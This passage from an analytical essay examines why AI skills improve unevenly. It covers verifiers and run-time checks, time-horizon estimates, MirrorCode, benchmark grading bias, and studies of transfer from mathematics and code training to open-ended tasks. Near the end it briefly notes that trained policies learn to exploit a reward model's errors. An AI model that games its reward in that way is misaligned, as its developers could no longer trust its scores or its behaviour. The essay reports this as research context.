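Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. If the training reward alone determined performance, the main drop would come between levels 2 and 3, where the verifier disappears. At level 1, a model rebuilding a calculator program can compare its output with the original's at any moment, while at level 2, a model sitting a chemistry exam can't look at the answer key, even if its developer used thousands of such keys in training.

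His main evidence is an estimate of time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, he puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he considers a ratio well above 100 plausible. He had expected a ratio of about 4. He thought the 50% horizon of the public models of March 2026 on such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years, if the models could spend about as much as a person would cost. His estimates for 90% reliability are far shorter.

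METR's tasks can also be scored by a program, so a company could train models on similar tasks. The lack of a verifier therefore can't explain why models do so much worse on them than on Greenblatt's tasks. The cause may instead be what the model can check while it works, or how the tasks are built. Greenblatt thinks that giving the models better tools than METR did would help somewhat, but that most of the gap exists because work on METR's tasks is harder to check and to improve step by step.

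A ratio of 20 need not mean that a model is vastly more skilled at one kind of task. Suppose a model makes mistakes that would ruin the task at a constant rate of $h$ per hour of human work, and catches a share $c$ of them in time to fix them. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$e^{-h(1-c)t}$$

and its 50% horizon is

$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{h(1-c)}$$

A model that catches 95% of its mistakes has a horizon 20 times as long as one that catches none, and a model that catches 99% has a horizon 100 times as long. As the fraction caught, $c$, approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit, which is why Greenblatt expects faster than exponential growth on these tasks. The formula assumes that mistakes arrive at a constant rate, which real mistakes don't, but it shows how a good test suite could produce his ratio without any difference in the model's underlying skill.

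Time horizons are also an uneven scale, so a horizon twenty times longer doesn't show how much harder the tasks are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

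#### Measurements of very long tasks

Since Greenblatt made his estimate, Epoch AI and METR have released MirrorCode, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. In each task, a model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the model can run the original program, read the documentation and test its own version against some of the benchmark's tests. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end. A task counts as solved only if the new program gives exactly the right output on every test, including the hidden ones, so a model can't pass by memorising the visible answers.

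One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% overall and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

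This is roughly what we would expect from Greenblatt's estimate, but it can't confirm the ratio. METR gives no figure for Opus 4.7 on its time-horizon page and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If we take 16 hours as the model's ordinary horizon and assume a 40-hour week, gotree is between 5 and 43 times as long. The range is wide because nobody timed an engineer doing the job. A single success also doesn't establish a 50% success rate.

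The original programs may also have been in the models' pretraining data, since all but a few are public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. So memorisation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

MirrorCode also doesn't show how much the run-time checks contributed, because every model had them. A direct experiment would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with the original program and the visible tests and once with only the documentation, and grade both sets of solutions with the hidden tests. If the scores barely changed, Greenblatt's explanation would be wrong. A large drop would support it, although part of the drop would come from losing information about what the program should do, not a way to catch mistakes.

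OpenAI published something close to this experiment in 2024. It tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50 of them. The system chose which to submit using public test cases, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function, and it scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have scored 156. The training was the same in both cases, so the extra 57 points came entirely from checking at run time. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the contest's grader did the checking and the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold.

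Mathematics fits Greenblatt's ranking less well. A model working on a FrontierMath problem can test a formula on small cases, but it has no reference answer and no full set of tests. Most such problems are therefore closer to level 2 than level 1, yet scores on them rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. Training rewards can explain much of that rise, but run-time tests can't. The two accounts are compatible if training rewards improve the individual steps and run-time checks let a model string together months' worth of them. FrontierMath problems are short compared with a multi-month software project, so they depend more on the quality of the steps.

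### Tasks that are easy to split up

One reply to Greenblatt accepts his observations but questions what they measure. Suppose a company has unlimited engineers, but each works on a project for only a few days before someone new takes over. They could still rebuild a program if they had the original and a set of tests. Each newcomer would pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing else had broken. The project might take a year of labour without anyone needing to understand more than a few days' worth of it.

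The reply therefore proposes a different horizon, the smallest $T$ for which a large supply of people could complete the task if each worked only $T$ hours. By this measure, the horizon for rebuilding a program might be a few days or a week, even if one person would need months. Searching for security flaws is similar, since many people can look in different places and then follow up the most promising leads. Models would then do well on these tasks partly because the tasks are easy to split up, whether or not developers had used them in training.

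He agreed that the horizon on this measure was quite likely a few days, and added that a model with a one-week horizon could still speed up AI research a great deal. He also suggested capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally need, because without a cap a huge crowd might complete almost any task.

Part of the ratio of 20 could come from how easily the work divides into smaller tasks. METR excludes long tasks that are trivial to divide. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Rebuilding a program falls between those two cases, because somebody has to design its structure but much of the work consists of separate features.

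The effects of run-time checking and decomposition are hard to separate because the same tests provide both. The model can use the tests to check whether its latest change worked, and the tests also divide the project into small jobs. Comparing tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how well they divide would help separate the two effects.

Greenblatt gave two kinds of task to the same set-up of cooperating AI agents. On two large software projects, which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem that was just as easy to check, improving something experts had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

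These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of unnamed tasks, so the numbers deserve little weight. But the contrast is large, and results were easy to check in both cases. Checking seems to help most when many small improvements add up to the goal. When the solution depends on one good idea, there is no progress to measure until someone has it. Greenblatt treats the need for ideas as separate from checkability. He lists distributed systems and algorithm-heavy programs among the software that is harder to build piece by piece.

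MirrorCode could provide a better test, because its programs range from simple utilities to interpreters, cryptography and compression. Engineers could rate in advance how easily each program divides into separate jobs, and researchers could then compare programs that would take people equally long. If the reply is right about how much decomposition matters, models should fail more often on the programs that are harder to divide, even when the programs' tests are equally good.

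Tasks that are easy to split but hard to check, such as summarising 500 court rulings, would be informative too. Each summary is a separate job, but a program can't check whether it is fair. If models did such work as well as they rebuild software, the ability to check it would matter less than Greenblatt thinks.

### Benchmarks are built where grading is easy

People who build benchmarks need fast grading almost as much as people who train models do. METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. If the average task took a person eight hours and an expert could grade an attempt in 5% of that time (24 minutes), grading a single model would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A program does the same job in minutes, so METR, like most organisations that test models, has relied on tasks a program can grade.

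Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only problems with easily graded answers that human experts can solve within several hours. Most such tests are now too easy for leading models. Requiring easily graded answers also limits which skills a benchmark measures within a subject. For example, a FrontierMath answer is only an integer or some other object that is easy to write down, such as a matrix. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that human competitions with this format usually require rather different skills from proof-based competitions and from the work of mathematicians. This objection is weaker than it was in 2025, because AI systems have since proved major open problems, but a FrontierMath score by itself is still little evidence of how well a model can write proofs.

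The bias is probably worst for long tasks. A ten-minute programming job usually has a clear goal. In a project that lasts months, people have to decide what to build and which compromises to accept, and often they can't say exactly what would count as success until they are well into the work. These projects are hard to grade, so benchmarks rarely include them, and the long tasks that benchmarks do include are unusually well defined.

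METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because he compares projections with measurements from other kinds of tasks, but even a much smaller gap would matter to someone using benchmarks to predict what models can do at work.

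Easy grading can also make it hard to see which skills have improved. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected the 52 benchmarks that developers had used for three families of models, and found that at least one family had passed 80% on 27 of them. These solved benchmarks most often tested mathematics, common sense, general knowledge or reading comprehension, while coding and tool use looked comparatively difficult. The results don't show that models were worse at code than at reading comprehension, because 92% of the unsolved benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025. Once models pass an old test, researchers write a harder one, most often for skills they care about. A count of solved benchmarks therefore depends heavily on how recently researchers have replaced them.

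Two of OpenAI's results from 2024 show uneven gains even where the grading method stayed the same, which is evidence against the idea that judged work improved just as fast without anyone recording it. The GPQA questions in physics, chemistry and biology come from one benchmark with the same kind of grading, yet the gains differed by a factor of four. (Biology has few questions, so its figure is noisy.) In the preference test, which used human judges for every category, o1-preview won easily on technical prompts but lost on personal writing.

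However, both results concern the first months of reasoning models. Nobody seems to have published results from repeating the preference test with each new generation. To find out how fast judged work has improved since, researchers could collect essays, research plans and stories from models of 2024, 2025 and 2026, remove the labels and have the same judges score them together with work by people. Scoring everything at once would keep the judges' standards from rising as models improve. Researchers could then report the scores as percentiles among human writers, like the Codeforces figures, to put gains in writing and programming on the same scale.

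There are established ways to do the judging. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI proofs by the criteria they used for the students. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, short-story contests and the best-paper awards at machine-learning conferences. Such judging is needed more as the easily graded tests run out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks and reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of capability. To decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers, who said it could not.

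### What companies choose to train

A skill can improve because companies choose to spend money training it. Code is the clearest candidate, because programmers pay for AI tools and AI companies can use better coding models in their own work. Companies would therefore have reasons to concentrate on code even if it were harder to check. If this explanation is right, two equally checkable skills should improve at different rates in different companies, which verifiability alone would not predict.

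Mathematics and software allow such a comparison because both have good verifiers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164, despite its lower overall score. In most earlier generations, too, Claude models scored higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than they did overall, although the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less by Opus 4.7.

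The differences are small but persistent. The verifiers can't be the cause, because both companies have access to them. Different priorities are a likely cause, though the published scores don't show what either company trained on. Both companies' models are very strong in both subjects, so priorities could account for a gap of only a few points.

Some easily checked skills have lagged much further. Epoch AI laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual and asked at which step each piece first appeared. The answers are trivial to grade, and people can probably do the task in well under half an hour, but the top models scored only around 40% in spring 2026. A program can also easily check who won a card game, and people get better over a run of games, but the available evidence, which Epoch AI calls patchy, suggests that models do not. A verifier is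 evidently not enough, since the developer also has to think the skill is worth training.

Data could matter in two ways. First, before reinforcement learning starts, the model must have trained on enough text about a subject to get some answers right. Code and mathematics are plentiful online, but so are essays, novels and political arguments, so the quantity of text alone doesn't explain why mathematics improved more than writing. Second, reinforcement learning needs a large collection of problems with trustworthy answers, which is scarcer than text. Contests, textbooks and software projects with test suites supply these problems for mathematics and code. Philosophy has no similar collection because its questions have no agreed answers.

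The effects of developers' choices and the training reward are hard to separate because the reward also influences what developers choose. A company can get a usable reward much more cheaply from a thousand programming tasks with tests than from a thousand essay questions without answers. It may choose code because code sells, because the reward works, or for both reasons, and published benchmark scores look the same in each case. A company could help distinguish these explanations by putting as much money and effort into a skill graded by judgment, such as writing or research planning, as it puts into code. If that skill then improved as fast as programming had, the earlier gap would mostly reflect priorities. If it still lagged, the quality of the reward would be the likelier cause.

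## Transfer from mathematics and code to open-ended tasks

Transfer occurs when a model improves on kinds of task that its training data did not contain. If practising mathematics also made a model better at writing essays or planning research, it would matter much less that no program can mark an essay. Researchers measure transfer by testing a model on other subjects before and after training it on one. Most published experiments test subjects that a program can still mark, such as medical exam questions, and only a few test tasks with no single correct answer.

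### Transfer between checkable subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, 14 of them on mathematics or code alone, with the models they started from. They used four tests of mathematics, seven of programming and five of what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on tests from the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the other tests.

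Training on either mathematics or code improved scores in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on the mathematics tests and 4.8 on programming, while models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on programming and 15.4 on mathematics. But models trained on either or both subjects lost 0.3 points on the knowledge tests.

A few extreme cases have a large effect on these averages. One model fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where it has to decide whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would score about 50%, so the grader probably failed to recognise most of the model's answers, rather than the model losing the ability to read tables. Another model rose from 4.3% to 64.7% on the same test, and the grader seems to have missed most of its initial answers. The median changes across the 18 models are in the same direction as the averages, with a gain of 1.7 points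 on familiar subjects and a loss of 2.5 on unfamiliar ones, but the exact sizes mean little.

The released models also differ in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings, each time on 40,000 problems from one area (mathematics, code or the knowledge subjects). The run on the knowledge subjects produced a statistically significant gain in mathematics, but none of the three runs produced a significant overall gain on the tests outside its own area. The mathematics run gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. On the knowledge tests, its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7% in finance, barely changed in law and rose by two points on questions about medical research papers. When the team repeated the mathematics run with a Llama model, accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.4 points, so the direction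 of the effect depends on the starting model.

Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two subjects call for similar reasoning. To check this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each test and had GPT-4o label every step as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps in two subjects, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P,Q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

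The difference between two subjects' mixes of steps is zero if the mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge subjects. The first figure fits the explanation that training transfers between subjects with similar steps. Under that explanation, the other two figures imply that training on mathematics should prepare a model for the knowledge tests much better than training on code. But the model trained on mathematics averaged 51.6% on those five tests and the one trained on code averaged 52.2%, so similar steps can explain only part of the transfer.

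A different explanation comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. "Simulation" means working out what a program does without running it. The gains, in percentage points, were:

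| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
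| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on science questions raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Logic scores improved substantially only after training on logic problems. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 42.2% after logic training and stayed at 4.1% after training on mathematics, code or science. A 32-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern.

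Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science improve easily because they were common in the model's pretraining data, and almost any reinforcement learning brings out that knowledge. In their view, subjects that were rare in pretraining need training problems of their own. This fits the finding that even random rewards raise mathematics scores in a closely related Qwen model. Some of the transfer into mathematics may therefore have little to do with what the model learned from the science questions.

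Transfer also depends on how difficult the test and training problems are. Logic training raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of easy programming problems, from 72.6% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% reached with code training. On the harder LiveCodeBench, logic training reached only 12.2%, against 18.6% for code training. Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. Keeping mainly the difficult mathematics problems for training raised accuracy on the AIME contest from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered it on HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%.

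Transfer can be large even between subjects that look very different. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on constraint puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of a set of very hard mathematics problems that the model solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Searching, checking and backing out of dead ends are useful in both puzzles and mathematics.

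If exposure in pretraining is what matters, ordinary prose should also be easy to improve, since pretraining data contains so much of it. GURU can't test this because all six of its domains have checkable answers.

### Two experiments with the same mathematics problems

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) included tests further from mathematics, such as answering questions in a conversation and following formatting instructions. They first examined more than 20 released models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The training method seemed to explain much of the difference between models, as gains from reinforcement learning transferred better than gains from imitating worked solutions.

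They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Imitating a larger model's solutions badly damaged other abilities. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and the score on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised both scores slightly and shifted the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did.

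To summarise transfer, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\mathrm{math}}}$$

A value of 100 would mean that the other tests improved as much, in relative terms, as mathematics. The model trained by reinforcement learning had a value of 79.6 for other reasoning tests and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning. Each value depends heavily on one test with a very low starting score. The 79.6 falls to about 15 without ACPBench, a planning test on which the model improved from 10.7% to 65.4%, and the 29.3 falls to about 5 without CoQA, a conversational test.

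A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same mathematics problems and the same starting model:

| Test | Huan and colleagues: before and after | Cheng, Huang and colleagues: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
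| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (made-up information) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The untrained model is the same in both columns, yet its planning score is 10.7% in one and 54.3% in the other. Most of the 55-point jump in the earlier study therefore probably came from how the team ran the test. Science and programming scores improved in both studies. Instruction-following scores stayed level in one and fell in the other, so these studies give little reason to think that mathematics training improves instruction following.

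The newer study also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems. Its score on a tool-use test rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such reversals with a simplified model in which the policy first chooses a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. After training, its chance of choosing $z$ on a new problem $x'$ is

$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \propto \pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

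where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the probabilities before and after training, the $x_i$ are the training problems, and $c$ measures how much the new problem resembles each of them in the model's internal representation.

Suppose the policy uses algebra half the time and trial and error the other half, and training on one problem raises its use of algebra there to 90%. On a new problem, its use of algebra also rises from 50% to 90% if $c=1$, and to 75% if $c=0.5$. This produces transfer if algebra works on the new problem. If only trial and error works there, the chance of choosing a suitable strategy falls from 50% to 10% when $c=1$ and to 25% when $c=0.5$, so the same training causes forgetting.

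The team found some sign of such shifts in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The mathematics assumes a fixed list of strategies and unrealistically tidy training problems, so it can show how the reversals could arise but can't predict which tasks will benefit.

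### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

The most informative experiment on open-ended tasks is in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change both the training tasks and the scoring method, since RLVR pairs mathematics problems with a verifier and RLHF pairs chat requests with a reward model. If the RLHF model writes better replies, either difference could be the cause.

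The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm in every run, making 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects with reference answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

They measured open-ended quality with two benchmarks on which a judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and adjusts for the length of the response. Arena-Hard has 500 more difficult requests. Both scores are win rates, so 50% would mean the model did as well as the GPT-4 model it was compared with. The main results were:

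| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
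| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics RLVR clearly improved the model's replies to open-ended requests, although it never practised on any. The run with chat prompts and a reward model shows how much more was possible on the same budget. As a share of that run's gain, mathematics RLVR achieved

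$$\frac{29.9-4.3}{61.2-4.3}\approx 45\%$$

on AlpacaEval 2 and

$$\frac{64.2-26.5}{79.4-26.5}\approx 71\%$$

on Arena-Hard.

More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The AlpacaEval score was 27.2% after 5 passes through the mathematics problems, 29.7% after 10 and 29.9% after 15. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. With chat prompts and the reward model, by contrast, the AlpacaEval score was still rising at the end, from 45.1% after 10 passes to 61.2% after 15.

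Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was stronger. On MATH500, chat training achieved 93% of the gain achieved by training with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which mathematics and code improve regardless of the prompts and reward, while open-ended quality needs a reward model and suitable prompts.

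The asymmetry is weaker on harder mathematics. On the AIME, chat training achieved 61% of the verifier's gain, between the two figures for transfer from mathematics to chat. (That percentage is very rough, because the two AIME scores differ by only 2.6 points and repeating one of the other runs with a different random seed changed its score by 1.5.) The direction of transfer may therefore matter less than how easily a test improves. Chat training with only 1,000 prompts already raised MATH500 to 76.4%, more than half of the gain from 5,000.

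After chat training, the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so better formatting doesn't explain all of the gains. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise correct reasoning to some extent. Another possible explanation is that Qwen's mathematics improves under almost any training, as the GURU results suggest. A run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

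The two runs at the extremes of the table, mathematics with a verifier and chat with a reward model, are 31.3 points apart on AlpacaEval, and most of that gap comes from the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model while keeping the mathematics problems adds 4.4 points. Replacing the problems with chat requests then adds the other 26.9. The reward matters more with the many-subject questions, where the same change of reward adds 12.7 points, presumably because correct responses to those questions vary more in quality than correct responses to competition problems.

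The team couldn't test chat requests with a verifier because the requests have no reference answers. The experiment shows that verifiers did not produce the full gain on questions with one correct answer, but it leaves open whether another kind of check on open-ended responses could do better.

Developers can combine mathematics RLVR with chat training, and the order seems to matter. Mathematics RLVR followed by chat training gave 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, better than either alone, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. A finished model can therefore be good at open-ended tasks despite weak transfer from mathematics, but much of that ability has to come from something other than RLVR.

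### How much of the gain is learning to answer

A base model asked for advice may answer and then keep going, repeating itself or inventing further questions. Any training that teaches it to stop after one answer will raise its win rate, even if the advice gets no better. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics.

As a rough estimate, if all the cut-off responses lost, the untrained model won about 36% of the comparisons in which it finished (26.5 divided by 0.744). Training it only to finish its responses would then raise its score from 26.5% to about 36%, which is a quarter of the gain from mathematics RLVR. Fixing other basic faults, such as ignoring part of the request, could account for more of the gain.

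A better test is to start from a model that already knows how to answer. Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The share of the chat run's gain that mathematics RLVR achieved was:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
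| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

Llama had plenty of room to improve, since chat training raised its win rates by 14.3 and 19.9 points, but mathematics RLVR raised them by only 2.5 and 1.2. This suggests that much of what transferred in the Qwen models was basic skill in answering. But Llama also learned less mathematics (its MATH500 score rose by 3.2 points, against 8.2 for the smaller Qwen model), so it had less to transfer.

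*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) avoids that problem. It first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 14 million examples, including 4.3 million chats, so the model could already hold a conversation before RLVR was applied in one domain at a time. Mathematics training raised the 2024 AIME score from 56.0% to 77.7%. It also raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 42.7% to 58.5%, a larger gain than science training produced. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, mathematics training raised the score only from 38.4% to 40.1%, while training on instructions raised it to 59.5%. Mathematics training thus produced 8% of the gain from training directly on instructions, and the equivalent figure on a test of using software tools was 3%.

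A program can mark both of those tests, so they are weak evidence about essay quality. Still, a model that could already answer made a large gain in mathematics and almost none on ordinary instructions. Given this and the Llama result, the 45% and 71% look like upper estimates for the models people use, which have all been trained to answer before or alongside RLVR.

### What the judges reward

The win rates also depend on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then judged three of the runs again with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini, the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% for mathematics RLVR and from 61.2% to 21.9% for chat training, but the order stayed the same. Gemini did not score the untrained model, so we can't calculate exactly what share of chat training's gain mathematics RLVR achieved under this judge. Assuming the untrained model would have scored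 zero gives an upper limit of 41% on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard.

Agreement between two judge models doesn't guarantee that people would agree with them. Chat training used a reward model built to predict preferences, and the benchmarks used other models as judges. If all of these models favor the same superficial features, the chat run's score is inflated and the share credited to mathematics is too low. Length is an obvious candidate, since the median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens after chat training and about 440 after training with a verifier. However, AlpacaEval's score already adjusts for length, and on Arena-Hard the chat run's advantage hardly changed after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%). Shared biases toward less visible features are harder to rule out without human judges.

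Chat quality, even if measured perfectly, would be a poor guide to research quality. The training requests included a teacher asking for help with a school science project and someone looking for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A good reply to either is clear, complete and suited to the person asking. A research plan can have all those qualities and still address a question that isn't worth answering, or leave out an objection that only a specialist would spot.

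### Larger models, long tasks and research

Yin and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion parameters, without the long thinking that leading models now do before they answer. Responses during training were limited to 3,072 tokens. Longer thinking might increase transfer from mathematics to open-ended work, for example if a model learned to draft an argument, look for errors and revise it. It might equally improve the model's mathematics alone, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

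Evidence from much larger models conflicts, and it mostly concerns agents, which use tools to take many actions in sequence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning restricted to programming and search did not improve results on three other tests of tool use, including one of customer service conversations, but that training on a wide variety of artificial agent tasks did. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that training on about 120,000 programming environments improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

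The two reports used different models and tests, so their results could both be right. The results may differ because programming teaches an agent to investigate problems and recover from errors, which helps on similar technical tasks, but doesn't teach it to follow a shop's refund policy while talking to a customer. Neither report tests whether agents trained on code become better at work that someone has to judge.

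Smaller studies have begun to examine what makes agent skills transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to new environments when their training environments gave them more information to sift through and required more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw also helped. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained models on series of four tasks in a game-like environment. The models improved on longer series and, to some degree, in new environments. These tasks are longer than a single mathematics problem, but a program can still check whether the agent succeeded.

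No published study appears to have tested whether RLVR on mathematics or code improves research judgement, for example by asking experts whether a model trained only on checkable problems had become better at posing research questions or interpreting ambiguous results. Mathematics training raised GPQA scores in most of the models tested, though the score of Yin and colleagues' smaller Qwen model didn't change and Gemma's fell by about two points. Some benefit to research is therefore plausible, because research also involves technical problems, and a model that reasons more reliably should make fewer mistakes on them. The experiments offer almost no evidence about whether training improves a model's choice of what to work on, because every prompt already specified the question.

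## Training on answers that no rule can check

Training on mathematics only partly improves open-ended work, so developers also look for ways to reward open-ended work directly. RLHF already does this with a reward model. Yin and colleagues got their best chat results using a reward model, but policies learn to exploit such a model's errors. Newer methods give the scorer something to judge answers against, such as a reference answer, a list of criteria or examples of human work.

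### Letting a model compare answers with a reference

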